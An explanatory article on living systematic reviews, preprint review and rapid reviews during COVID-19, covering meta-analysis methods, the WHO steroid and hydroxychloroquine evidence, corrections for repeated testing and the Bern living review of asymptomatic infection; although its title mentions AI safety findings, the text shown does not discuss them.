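# Living systematic reviews and rapid preprint review during COVID-19, and their use for AI safety findings

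## What living reviews and preprint overlays are, and why the pandemic produced them

A living systematic review is a summary of all the research on a question, whose authors keep searching for new studies and updating it as they appear. A preprint overlay is a journal that publishes expert reviews of papers hosted on other organisations' servers, often before any ordinary journal has accepted those papers. Both ideas are older than COVID-19, but the pandemic gave researchers a pressing reason to use them. Governments and hospitals had to make decisions within days, while journals took weeks or months to check a paper and teams summarising research for doctors often took more than a year.

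In March 2020, experts at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health had to advise the public, the health services and policymakers on matters such as who was most likely to fall severely ill. Up-to-date reviews of the research were not readily available, according to *Rapid reviews for rapid decision-making during the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic* (Fretheim, Brurberg and Forland, 2020). On 26 March, a small team at the institute published its own summary of how age and other illnesses affect severity, and found three studies that could separate the two effects. Three weeks later, the team could include twelve.

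Journals could not supply checked studies at that pace. Life sciences papers usually take about six months to go from submission to acceptance, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021). Journals also reject almost half of all submissions, and the authors then start again at another journal. Publishers sped up the process for COVID-19 papers, but many researchers posted preprints instead of waiting. Preprints are papers made public before peer review at a journal. Preprint servers, such as medRxiv for medicine and bioRxiv for biology, run basic checks on submissions but leave readers to judge the science.

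*Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis* (Waltman, Pinfield et al., 2021), a report for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), estimated that about 150,000 peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers and other outputs appeared between January 2020 and April 2021, along with about 40,000 preprints. Fraser and colleagues counted just over 19,000 COVID-19 publications by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them preprints, and more than 125,000 by the end of October, when the preprint share had fallen to about 25%. Earlier epidemics produced far fewer preprints. Authors posted 78 about Zika to bioRxiv during the whole 2015–2016 epidemic and 10 about Ebola during the West African outbreak, compared with more than 10,000 about COVID-19 on bioRxiv and medRxiv in ten months.

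In the RoRI report, Waltman and colleagues could find a preprint version for only 5% of the peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers, though they thought the true figure was a little higher. This is compatible with the larger shares above, because a quarter of all the papers can be preprints even if few journal articles began as one. The 5% matters for judging preprint review, since reviewers of preprints can catch errors only in papers that authors post early, and by this estimate the great majority of journal articles were never posted to a preprint server.

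### Checking single papers in public

Preprint review is expert criticism of a preprint, made and published outside the journal the authors may submit the paper to. Anyone can read it, whereas an ordinary journal usually sends its referees' reports only to the authors and editors.

The editors of an overlay journal choose papers from preprint servers, ask experts to review them and publish the reviews, while the papers stay on the servers. MIT Press set up one such journal, Rapid Reviews: COVID-19, for the pandemic. Some overlay journals publish only links to the papers they have accepted. A journal club is a less formal group of researchers, often from one department, who meet to critique a recent paper. Their discussions normally go unpublished, but during the pandemic some clubs wrote up their criticism and posted it.

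The F1000 publishing platforms use a similar model. They publish an article after some editorial checks and then post signed referees' reports beside it. Waltman and colleagues found that of 364 COVID-19 articles published on these platforms up to April 2021, 178 had passed review by the time of their analysis, typically after two to three months of reviewing. Publishing first gives readers the article sooner but does little to speed up the review, so in the first weeks they have an unreviewed article, much as on a preprint server. Waltman and colleagues judged the pandemic's preprint review initiatives as a whole to be innovative but still small and experimental.

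### Summarising many papers

A single paper, even a sound one, rarely settles a medical question. In a systematic review, reviewers search for all studies on a question by a stated method, appraise each one and summarise them. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews for health care, teaches the steps in a fixed order in its training slides *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022). Reviewers define the question, decide which studies will qualify and plan their methods before they search. They then select studies, extract data, judge the flaws in each study and analyse the results. This order makes it harder to pick studies that suit a conclusion. Normally two people screen every title, so one can catch what the other misses.

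Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) reported in *Living Systematic Reviews* that more than a year commonly passed between a review team's last search and publication. In research on brain and spinal injuries, the median time for a study to reach a published review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years, depending on how the studies were grouped. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews that have not been updated omit new evidence that would substantially change their conclusions about a treatment's benefits or harms.

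### Meta-analysis, with invented numbers

Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of several studies' results into one estimate. The simplest general method is a weighted average in which precise studies count for more. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta analysis* gives the inverse-variance formula:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled estimate = sum of (estimate × weight) / sum of weights

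The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move a study's result. The pooled estimate also has a standard error. The variance of the pooled estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, according to lecture slides by Veroniki (2018).

Suppose three trials have tested whether a drug shortens hospital stays. **All numbers in this example are invented.** A minus sign means that patients on the drug went home sooner than patients on placebo.

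| Invented trial, in order of publication | Difference in days | Standard error | Weight | Pooled estimate so far (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2 | 0.25 | −4.0 (−7.9 to −0.1) |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1.6 (−3.4 to 0.2) |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.5) |

Once all three trials are included, the weighted results add up to (−4 × 0.25) + (−1 × 1) + (0 × 4) = −2 and the weights add up to 5.25, so the weighted average is −2 / 5.25, or about −0.4 days. A plain average would have been −1.7 days, because it gives the small, imprecise trial A as much weight as trial C.

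The trials' results differ, and some of the variation may be heterogeneity, meaning variation beyond what chance would produce. A common check squares each trial's distance from the pooled estimate, multiplies the square by the trial's weight and adds up the results. If chance were the only cause of variation, the total for three trials would average 2. Here it is 4.2. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about one time in eight, so the check is only suggestive evidence of heterogeneity. Heterogeneity may come from the patients (perhaps trial A enrolled sicker people) or from how the researchers ran the trials.

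Reviewers who suspect heterogeneity often use a random-effects model. They assume that the drug's true effect differs from trial to trial and that these true effects follow a normal distribution (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*). The calculation adds the estimated variance between trials to each trial's own variance, which makes the trials' weights more equal. With one standard way of estimating that extra variance, the answer in the example moves from −0.4 to −0.9 days, with an interval from −2.6 to 0.8, because the small trial now counts for more.

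Risk of bias is a separate judgement of how far flaws in a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. If doctors in trial C could guess which treatment the next patient would receive, and steered their sickest patients towards the drug, the trial's result of zero might hide a real benefit. The formula would still give trial C 76% of the total weight, because weight depends only on precision. Leaving the trial out would return the estimate to −1.6 days. Reviewers therefore appraise each study separately. In an older Cochrane handbook, this appraisal covered how researchers assigned patients to groups and concealed the assignment, who knew which treatment a patient received, and whether data or outcomes were missing from the report.

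A meta-analyst usually works from published summary figures. Sometimes a trial's investigators share individual participant data, the records for each participant behind those figures, and the meta-analyst can then recalculate the result. A network meta-analysis compares several competing drugs at once, including pairs never tested directly against each other. For example, if one trial compares drug X with placebo and another compares drug Y with placebo, the two together give an indirect comparison of X with Y.

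### Two things called "rapid review"

A rapid evidence review is a systematic review shortened to save time. *Paper 2: Performing rapid reviews* notes that no definition is universally accepted and that practice varies. The Norwegian team's reviews were among the quicker ones, taking one to three days. One person, not two, screened each title, and the team appraised studies without formal checklists and described the findings in words without a meta-analysis. Two team members discussed every conclusion, and at least two subject experts read each manuscript. By 19 April 2020 the team had published eight of these reviews, each with a printed warning of the "inherent risk of overlooking key evidence or making misguided judgements". Fretheim and colleagues expected to move back towards the full procedure in the following weeks and months.

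Publishers also use "rapid review" to mean quick peer review of a single paper. The journal Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 published critiques of individual preprints, and the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative was largely a publishers' effort to speed up refereeing. Neither produced rapid evidence reviews. The distinction matters because a hurried summary of the evidence may miss a relevant study, while a hurried referee may overlook a flaw in the paper under review.

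### Keeping a review alive

Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review in 2014 to combine full review methods with current results. The team keeps its search running and selects, appraises and analyses new studies as they arrive, rather than in a burst of work every few years. The review is published online in successive versions, and its authors may change over time. The amount of peer review depends on what has changed. If a search finds nothing new, the team need only update the search date. If new studies barely change the result, an editor's check may be enough. If they change the conclusions, outside referees should review the new version quickly.

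Repeated analysis can produce misleading early results, as the last column of the invented table shows. The first version, with trial A alone, shows a benefit of four days and an interval that just excludes zero. After two more trials, the benefit has almost disappeared. Elliott and colleagues warned that early estimates can be unstable, and that authors who retest the data at every update without adjustment will report too many false positives. Statisticians have adjustment methods, borrowed from trials in which investigators look at the data before the end, but their use in meta-analysis is disputed. Another option is a Bayesian analysis, which starts from stated prior assumptions and so reduces the swings in the estimate over the first few studies.

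Few questions deserve this much labour. In a 2017 article, *Living systematic review*, Elliott and co-authors named the circumstances in which it might be worthwhile, and guidance from Cochrane (2019) turned them into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The question is a particular priority for people making decisions.
2. The existing evidence leaves important uncertainty.
3. New evidence is likely to appear that will affect the conclusions.

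Cochrane asks review teams to search the core databases monthly and to write down in advance the rules for when new studies go into the review. It also encourages teams to link the review to a living guideline, a set of recommendations that a panel revises whenever new evidence would change one of them. When the conditions for a living review no longer hold, the review can return to ordinary updating.

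Treatments for COVID-19 clearly met the conditions. One clinical trials database listed 300 COVID-19 studies in April 2020 and more than 3,000 by September, according to Cochrane's *Living systematic reviews highlight latest evidence* (2020). A Cochrane review of convalescent plasma, the antibody-containing part of blood from people who had recovered, included eight studies with 32 participants in May and 19 completed studies with more than 38,000 participants by October.

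### What the pilots had found before 2020

Cochrane had tried living reviews before the pandemic. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six pilot teams, three inside Cochrane and three outside, between September 2017 and August 2018. They interviewed 27 people and surveyed the teams monthly. The workload ranged from 3 to 300 search results to screen in a month, and from five minutes to 32 hours of the review authors' time. Millard and colleagues concluded that living reviews were feasible and acceptable to the people who made them. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the teams had chosen to take part, the interviewers worked on the pilot programme, and a year is a short test of a method whose main difficulty is keeping the work going.

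The publication record was less encouraging than the interviews. Only one team, reviewing ways to get children to eat fruit and vegetables, formally republished its review during the pilot, which it did twice. The team studying Zika virus and neurological disorders began with 101 studies and found 96 more within about six months. It posted daily updates on a website but had not published a new version of the review by the end of the pilot. A team reviewing delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections found no new studies, and its authors were pleased to be able to say so with confidence.

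Much of the trouble was with publishing. *Results from the evaluation of the pilot living systematic reviews*, the fuller report by Millard, Synnot and colleagues, describes copyright questions, slow clearance at American institutions and a Cochrane website that did not clearly show which reviews were living or what had changed. One team outside Cochrane cut its updates from monthly to every three months because of such delays. Each republished Cochrane review also received a new identifier, which split its citations between versions and reduced the academic credit its authors received. Money and stamina were also concerns. Five of the six reviews had some funding for staff, but one Cochrane author called the work "a job that never ends", and almost all interviewees thought that continuing depended on further funding and support.

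Several participants had suggested disease outbreaks as a good use for living reviews, and Cochrane repeated the suggestion in its revised guidance of December 2019. It also advised teams to commit resources cautiously, because no research had yet compared the cost of maintaining a living review with the cost of updating a review conventionally.

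## Drug trials: living meta-analyses and the WHO living guideline

Researchers started almost 700 clinical trials of possible COVID-19 treatments in the first quarter of 2020, and one in five tested the related malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021, *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19 from an international collaborative*). Most trials of these two drugs were small, so researchers had to combine their results and repeat the analysis whenever a new trial came out.

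Two large teams ran living reviews of COVID-19 drugs in general. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues ran COVID-NMA, a Cochrane review. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* describes how they mapped all the trials, synthesised the results, and updated both every week on an open website. Reed Siemieniuk and colleagues published the other review, *Drug treatments for covid-19* (2020), in the medical journal BMJ. According to the NHS's summary of the review, it directly informed the World Health Organization's (WHO) living guideline on COVID-19 drugs. Both teams relied mainly on randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug, so that the groups should otherwise be alike.

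### From trial report to recommendation

RECOVERY, a large British trial, tested several drugs at once. On 16 June 2020 its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. They posted a preprint six days later, and a journal published the results on 17 July. A review team had to find these reports, recognise that they described the same trial and turn them into numbers that a guideline panel could use.

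In the early months, two COVID-NMA reviewers independently searched medRxiv and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, every day. They checked for missed studies in secondary sources such as L·OVE, a database of COVID-19 studies, according to *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*. The team later searched only L·OVE and Cochrane's own register of COVID-19 studies. The BMJ team searched a WHO database daily and used a machine-learning model to pick out likely randomised trials.

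In both teams, two people independently screened each report and extracted its data, and a third person settled disagreements. The BMJ reviewers also matched preprints to later journal articles by registration number, investigators and recruitment dates to avoid counting patients twice.

Reviewers then rated each trial's risk of bias, which can depend on the outcome measured. Doctors who know which patients received a drug may judge symptoms too generously, but they are unlikely to be wrong about whether a patient has died.

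The next step was the network meta-analysis. Most COVID-19 trials compared a drug with placebo or standard care, so standard care was the link between the drugs. The usual measure for deaths is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of death in the treated group by the odds in the comparison group. A value below 1 favours the drug. For an indirect comparison of drug X with drug Y, the analyst subtracts on a logarithmic scale:

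log odds ratio (X against Y) = log odds ratio (X against standard care) − log odds ratio (Y against standard care)

The variances of the two results add up, so an indirect comparison is less precise than either result alone. As an invented example, suppose the log odds ratios are −0.4 for X and −0.1 for Y, each with a standard error of 0.1. The difference is −0.3, with a standard error of √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. This gives an odds ratio for X against Y of 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.98. If some trials also compare X with Y directly, the model combines the direct and indirect evidence.

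The subtraction is only fair if "standard care" means much the same in both sets of trials, and during the pandemic it often did not. Iannizzi, Dorando and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological challenges for living systematic reviews conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic*, noted that early trials often gave hydroxychloroquine as part of usual care, while trials that recruited after July 2020 often gave steroids. A drug that improved on standard care in April might have added little to a steroid in October. The BMJ team handled one such case by reporting the benefit of interleukin-6 blockers, which reduce inflammation, specifically for patients who also took steroids.

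The BMJ team and the WHO panel both rated their certainty in each estimate using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, unexplained disagreement between trials, imprecise estimates, or patients and treatments that differ from the ones in question. They also lower it if they suspect that unfavourable results were not published.

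The certainty of evidence is separate from the size of an effect. In the fifth version of the BMJ review, Siemieniuk and colleagues estimated that remdesivir, an antiviral, prevented 29 hospital admissions per 1,000 patients with milder disease (interval 6 to 40). They rated the certainty of that evidence low and wrote that the drug "may" reduce admissions. They estimated a smaller effect for molnupiravir, another antiviral, at 19 admissions prevented per 1,000 (interval 5 to 29), but rated the certainty moderate and wrote that it "probably" reduces admissions.

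The WHO panel of clinicians, methods experts and patients used these estimates to weigh benefits against harms, costs and patients' likely preferences. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that almost all patients should receive (or avoid) the treatment, and a conditional one when the benefits and drawbacks are more closely balanced. WHO then published the recommendation with the evidence behind it, and the panel could reopen it when the next trial's results came out.

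### Steroids: 78 days

WHO's Rapid Evidence Appraisal for COVID-19 Therapies (REACT) group asked investigators for the results of their steroid trials before publication and combined them in a prospective meta-analysis, meaning one that researchers plan before they know the trials' results. *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Sterne, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the plan and was published on 24 August, nine days before the results.

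After RECOVERY announced its success with dexamethasone, investigators stopped several trials of hydrocortisone, another steroid, because they thought it unethical to withhold dexamethasone, according to *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?*. Those trials ended too small to give clear answers alone, which is partly why the trials needed combining.

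*Association Between Administration of Systemic Corticosteroids and Mortality Among Critically Ill Patients* (Sterne, Murthy and colleagues, 2020) combined seven trials from 12 countries with 1,703 critically ill patients. Of the 678 patients assigned to steroids, 222 died (33%), compared with 425 of the 1,025 who received usual care or placebo (41%).

| Analysis of deaths | Patients | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
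|---|---|---|
| All seven trials, fixed-effect model (main analysis) | 1,703 | 0.66 (0.53–0.82) |
| All seven trials, random-effects model | 1,703 | 0.70 (0.48–1.01) |
| Without RECOVERY | about 700 | 0.77 (0.56–1.07) |
| Dexamethasone, three trials | 1,282 | 0.64 (0.50–0.82) |
| Hydrocortisone, three trials | 374 | 0.69 (0.43–1.12) |
| Methylprednisolone, one trial | 47 | 0.91 (0.29–2.87) |

If 41% of patients die under usual care, an odds ratio of 0.66 corresponds to about 32% dying with steroids. The group rated the risk of bias as low for six of the seven mortality results and found few signs of heterogeneity. Serious adverse events were no more common with steroids in the six trials that reported them, with 64 among 354 patients given steroids and 80 among 342 patients not given them.

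The first two rows use the same data and have similar estimates, but only the first interval excludes 1, so the choice of model decided whether the result was statistically significant. A fixed-effect model estimates the average effect in these particular trials. A random-effects model also has to estimate how much the true effect varies between trials, and seven trials give little information about that. The group also used an adjustment that widens the interval to allow for this uncertainty.

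RECOVERY supplied 59% of the patients. Without it, the other trials' combined estimate was in the same direction, but its interval just included no effect. These trials added modest support from other countries and a hint that hydrocortisone works about as well as dexamethasone. That matters to a hospital that runs out of dexamethasone, but the evidence was weak because the hydrocortisone trials included only 94 deaths.

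On 2 September 2020, WHO strongly recommended steroids for patients with severe or critical COVID-19 and conditionally advised against them for milder disease. JAMA published the meta-analysis the same day. Janet Diaz, who led WHO's clinical response, told Medical Xpress (2020) that it was unprecedented to pool trial data before publication and then release the trials, the meta-analysis and the guidance together. The guidance came 78 days after the RECOVERY announcement and 58 days after the last patient follow-up in the seven trials.

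The British government approved dexamethasone for hospital patients on the basis of one large trial, the same day its results were announced, so many patients did not have to wait 78 days for the WHO guideline. The longer WHO process gave other countries an independent check and a recommendation that separated the patients likely to benefit from those who might not.

### Hydroxychloroquine: two trials outweigh the rest

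By contrast, the hydroxychloroquine evidence came from dozens of small trials and two big ones. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the drug for emergency use in March 2020, and 59% of one group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City received it that spring. After the agency withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, trial teams struggled to recruit participants, and many seemed likely to stop their trials without publishing results.

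Axfors and colleagues therefore sought unpublished results. They emailed the investigators of 83 trials, asking mainly how many patients each group contained and how many had died. Investigators of 47 trials replied. The final analysis covered 28 trials, half of them unpublished, with 10,319 patients. The 26 hydroxychloroquine trials included 10,012 patients and gave an odds ratio for death of 1.11 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.20). The chloroquine trials included only 307 patients, and the confidence interval, 0.15 to 21.13, was too wide to be useful.

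RECOVERY enrolled 47% of the patients in the 26 hydroxychloroquine trials, and WHO's international trial, Solidarity, enrolled 19%. Their share of the statistical weight was even larger, because a trial's weight in a meta-analysis of deaths depends mainly on how many of its patients died. About 26% of RECOVERY's patients died, which is roughly 1,210 of the 1,566 deaths in all the trials. Twelve trials had no deaths. Under the inverse-variance formula, RECOVERY had about 70% of the weight, Solidarity had about 15%, and the other 24 trials shared the remaining 15%.

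Adding up the patients from all 26 trials makes hydroxychloroquine look misleadingly beneficial. In total, 14.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 16.9% of the others. RECOVERY had unusually sick patients and assigned two to usual care for each one it assigned to hydroxychloroquine, so the comparison group had a larger share of high-risk patients. A meta-analysis compares patients within each trial before it combines the trials, and the apparent benefit disappears. In the trials with equal groups, 7.7% of patients on the drug died, compared with 7.1% of the others.

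The conclusion that the drug increases deaths is less certain than the interval suggests. Axfors and colleagues used an adjustment that scales the interval by how much the tr results differ. This often widens the interval, but can narrow it when the results agree more closely than expected by chance. The 12 trials without deaths add almost no disagreement but still count toward the number of trials, which probably helped narrow the interval here. A conventional calculation from the same numbers of patients and deaths gives an interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.25. Axfors and colleagues also tried other methods and reported compatible results, except for one that gave RECOVERY a weight of only 15% and produced a much wider interval. They reasonably rejected that model because it treated the largest trial as barely more informative than small ones.

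Either way, the data make a worthwhile benefit in hospital patients unlikely. They provide almost no evidence about people treated at home, because only three patients died in the five outpatient trials.

Including the unpublished trials changed little. Their combined odds ratio was 0.92 (interval 0.63 to 1.34), compared with 1.12 for the published trials, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They were still worth finding, because if the review team had relied only on journals and preprint servers, nobody could have ruled out that many favourable results had gone unpublished.

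WHO added a strong recommendation against hydroxychloroquine in December 2020, about six months after RECOVERY had stopped giving it to new patients for lack of benefit. The delay was more than twice as long as for steroids. Axfors and colleagues pointed out that RECOVERY's investigators published their positive results on dexamethasone sooner than their negative results on hydroxychloroquine. Axfors and colleagues' own meta-analysis, which they described as rapid, appeared in April 2021, six months after its final search.

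### The cost of looking repeatedly

Researchers usually conclude that a drug has an effect when the P value is below 0.05. The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing. A single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance grows if a living review team repeats the test at every update, as Elliott and colleagues had warned.

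If the tests were independent, ten of them would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Successive versions of a meta-analysis share most of their data, so the increase is smaller, but it is still considerable. These figures assume that the same amount of new data arrives before each look and that the trials have no heterogeneity:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Cut-off at every look that keeps the chance at 5% |
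|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |

The last column shows the simplest correction, which is to use a stricter cut-off at every look. Another method starts with a very strict cut-off and relaxes it later. For five looks, one common version requires a P value below about 0.000005 at the first look but only about 0.04 at the last. This suits living reviews because early results are the least stable, and the cut-off is only slightly stricter than usual once most of the data are in.

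A living review has no fixed number of looks, so statisticians have adapted the idea. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* (Juul, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) reports a third living review of COVID-19 drugs, the LIVING Project, which used trial sequential analysis. The analyst first calculates how many patients are needed to detect an effect of a chosen size, allowing for heterogeneity between trials. At each update, the cut-off for statistical significance depends on the fraction of that number enrolled so far. With a tenth of the patients, only an extremely strong result passes. The weakness is that the analyst has to choose the effect size and guess the heterogeneity, and different choices can lead to different conclusions from the same trials.

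REACT's main analysis, with a P value below 0.001, would pass the constant cut-off even for ten looks, while the hydroxychloroquine result, with a P value of 0.02, would fail it for five. REACT planned only one analysis, so it didn't need the correction, but the comparison gives an idea of how much more fragile the finding of harm was.

Some statisticians argue against correcting for repeated updates at all. Trial investigators who analyse their data early may stop recruiting, so their early analyses affect what data exist. Reviewers don't control the trials and only report what they have found so far. With a correction, two teams with the same trials could reach different conclusions because one had updated more often. And a doctor who opens the review today wants the best estimate from today's evidence, whatever earlier versions contained. On this view, it is better to report the estimate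 and its interval, rate the certainty, and stop treating 5% significance as the point where a question is settled.

That argument is strong when a panel weighs the whole body of evidence, as WHO's did, but weaker when people act as soon as a result becomes "significant". If investigators abandon their trials because of an early meta-analysis, as the hydrocortisone teams did because of RECOVERY's result, then the reviewers' repeated analyses do affect what data exist, and the trial that would have corrected a false positive may never be completed.

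The BMJ team used a Bayesian model, which does not adjust for the number of tests. Such a model protects against early false positives only if its prior assumptions are sceptical enough to shrink extreme results towards no effect. The team also had a cruder safeguard, analysing a treatment only if its trials had enrolled at least 100 patients or recorded at least 20 events, such as deaths. This rule excluded 198 of the 463 trials in the fifth version from the calculations.

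The estimates still changed between versions. In the first version, which included 23 trials, the estimated benefit of steroids was 37 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, according to the NHS's summary. By the fifth version it was 23 fewer, with an interval from 7 to 40. Some of that change may reflect different patients or better care, but an early estimate that was slightly too high would also be expected to shrink this way.

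### Preprints and retractions

All of these teams accepted preprints. Iannizzi and colleagues compared eight living reviews, including two of their own, and found preprints in every one. A team that waited for journal publication would often have had nothing to review. Including preprints created extra work later, because authors can revise a preprint without changing its identifier, so an ordinary search will not flag the new version. Several teams checked for new versions by hand, but none of the six reviews from other groups reported a real solution.

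Reviewers had to plan from the start for the possibility that a trial's published version would differ from its preprint. When a journal article appeared, some reviewers replaced the preprint data with the article's and appraised the trial again. Reviewers could also repeat the analysis without preprints to see whether the answer changed, as Iannizzi and colleagues suggested.

Both review teams kept checking trials after publication. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles of COVID-19* explains that COVID-NMA's team searched the Retraction Watch database, a catalogue of withdrawn papers, and removed retracted trials from the review. The BMJ team watched for retraction notices and for published concerns about trials. A living review can drop a bad trial at its next update, while a conventional review may include it for years. But watching for retractions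 catches only problems that someone else has already found. Risk-of-bias ratings do not fill this gap, because they start from the investigators' own account of what they did, which was a serious weakness in the case of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug.

### Several teams, nearly the same answer

COVID-NMA, the BMJ team and the LIVING Project all searched for the same trials, and each had two reviewers screen them. Other groups did much the same work for one-off reviews. Axfors and colleagues cited five earlier reviews that covered hydroxychloroquine, each limited to the handful of trials published by then. Some repetition is useful as a check, but here it took up the time of scarce reviewers when the small trials were already duplicating one another.

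On hydroxychloroquine and death, the results were close:

| Review | Measure | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Juul and colleagues, first edition, September 2020 | Risk ratio | 1.07 (0.97–1.19) |
| Juul and colleagues, second edition, March 2021 | Risk ratio | 1.09 (0.99–1.20) |
| Axfors and colleagues, April 2021 | Odds ratio | 1.11 (1.02–1.20) |

A risk ratio compares the proportions of patients who die, not the odds. In patients as sick as RECOVERY's, an odds ratio of 1.11 equals a risk ratio of about 1.08, so the three estimates are practically identical. Yet readers could draw different conclusions, because only Axfors and colleagues reported a clear increase in deaths. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, which combined 13 trials, found a risk ratio of 1.08 at 30 days, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.16, and described the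 increase as non-significant. The disagreement was about whether the lower end of the interval fell above or below 1, and the choice of statistical method was enough to change the answer.

The reviews differed more over trial quality. Axfors and colleagues found no relevant risk of bias overall and rated only one trial, with seven patients, as high risk. The 13-trial review had some or high concerns about bias in 11 trials. The ratings differed partly because Axfors and colleagues looked only at deaths, which are hard to misjudge, while the other review also covered outcomes such as clinical recovery.

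The findings on steroids conflicted more sharply. *Efficacy of COVID-19 Treatments in Intensive Care Unit* found no survival advantage in critically ill patients, and cited REACT's random-effects result as agreeing. It excluded RECOVERY because critically ill patients were only a subgroup of that trial. The rule is defensible, but it removed the most informative data on the question. The remaining trials were too small to settle it, so the result gives little reason to doubt that steroids work.

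The choice of study type also mattered. *Comparative efficacy and safety of pharmacological interventions for the treatment of COVID-19* compared 47 treatment regimens across 110 studies, but 70 of these were observational, meaning that patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. The review included observational studies only if they had adjusted for known differences between patients. Iannizzi and colleagues warned that observational studies had suggested benefits from hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma that later, better studies did not confirm.

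### When to publish, and when to stop

Living reviews that searched for new studies every day published updates less often. Iannizzi and colleagues, whose own reviews included Cochrane's on convalescent plasma, decided to publish new versions when large, well-planned trials were completed. They made an exception after the US Food and Drug Administration authorised plasma for emergency use, and published an update because doctors needed to know that the review's conclusion had not changed. Funding also affected the timing of updates.

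A published review could fall well behind between versions. The fifth version of the BMJ review included 463 trials, and more than half of them (267) were new since the fourth.

The BMJ team promised to update its review for up to two years, until July 2022. PubMed lists the fifth version, which includes trials identified by 1 December 2021. In 2026, the review's title still describes it as living. WHO updated its guideline for longer and issued a revised edition in November 2023.

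## Asymptomatic infection: the work of keeping one review current

Randomised drug trials are fairly easy to find because databases label them and investigators report them in a standard way. Many other questions about COVID-19 depended on observational studies, which are harder to find and compare. In March 2020, researchers at the University of Bern in Switzerland began a living review of one of these questions, how many infected people never develop symptoms. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes the work involved.

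The answer affected which control measures made sense. Health authorities can concentrate on testing, isolating the infected and quarantining their contacts if people with symptoms cause most infections, but social distancing matters more if people without symptoms do. Buitrago-Garcia, Egli-Gany and colleagues (2020) noted in *The role of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, the second version of the review, that early claims differed widely. A WHO report had described truly asymptomatic infection as apparently rare, while other authors claimed that the large majority of infections caused no symptoms.

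Part of the disagreement came from when researchers asked about symptoms. Someone who feels well on the day of a positive test may be presymptomatic and fall ill a few days later. Researchers who tested people only once counted presymptomatic people as asymptomatic, and often reported figures of 80% or more. The Bern team therefore accepted only studies that followed people up, for example until 14 days after the last possible exposure or for at least seven days after the first positive test.

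### Five searches and a growing backlog

The team published results from five searches:

| Date of search | New records to screen | First published | Studies of the asymptomatic proportion | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2020 | 89 | 29 April 2020 | 8 | 29% (23–37%) |
| 20 April 2020 | 230 | 24 May 2020 | 28 | 15% (10–22%) |
| 10 June 2020 | 688 | 28 July 2020 | 79 | 20% (17–25%) |
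| 2 February 2021 | 4,213 | 30 January 2022 | 94 | None given |
| 6 July 2021 | 3,018 | 26 May 2022 | 130 | None given |

The estimate halved between the first two versions, mainly because the team had found different kinds of study. In the first version, one group of 104 cruise-ship passengers made up two-thirds of the people counted, and 33 of them (32%) never developed symptoms. Most of the other studies investigated single families, each with at least one asymptomatic member. Investigators had probably written up those families because of that member, so the team called its 29% estimate an upper limit. The second version added reports on hospital patients, including 1,012 in Wuhan, of whom only 14 (1.4%) remained free of symptoms. People in hospital are more likely to be ill, so these reports were biased toward a low estimate.

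Buitrago-Garcia, Egli-Gany and colleagues (2020) published the third version in a journal in September 2020, as *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*. They estimated that 20% of infections remained asymptomatic. Until then, the team had kept pace with the literature, releasing each of the first three versions as a preprint within seven weeks of its search.

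The team then automated its searches with a script that ran every week on the Bern institute's COVID-19 database, which combined daily searches of four sources including PubMed and medRxiv. Each run added 100–200 new records to the screening list, and people still had to read them. One reviewer decided whether each study qualified and extracted its data, a second checked both steps, and a third settled disagreements. Two people independently judged the risk of bias.

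The core team of seven could not keep up, so from April 2021 it recruited twenty volunteers through its own contacts, all with experience of systematic reviews. Each agreed to give at least three hours a month, for a group total of at least 60. The core team had to write guidance, train the volunteers and give each one feedback. Heron and colleagues advise other teams to weigh that time against the time volunteers save. Some volunteers did enough to qualify as authors, and the number of authors rose from eight on the 2020 journal article to twenty on the 2022 article.

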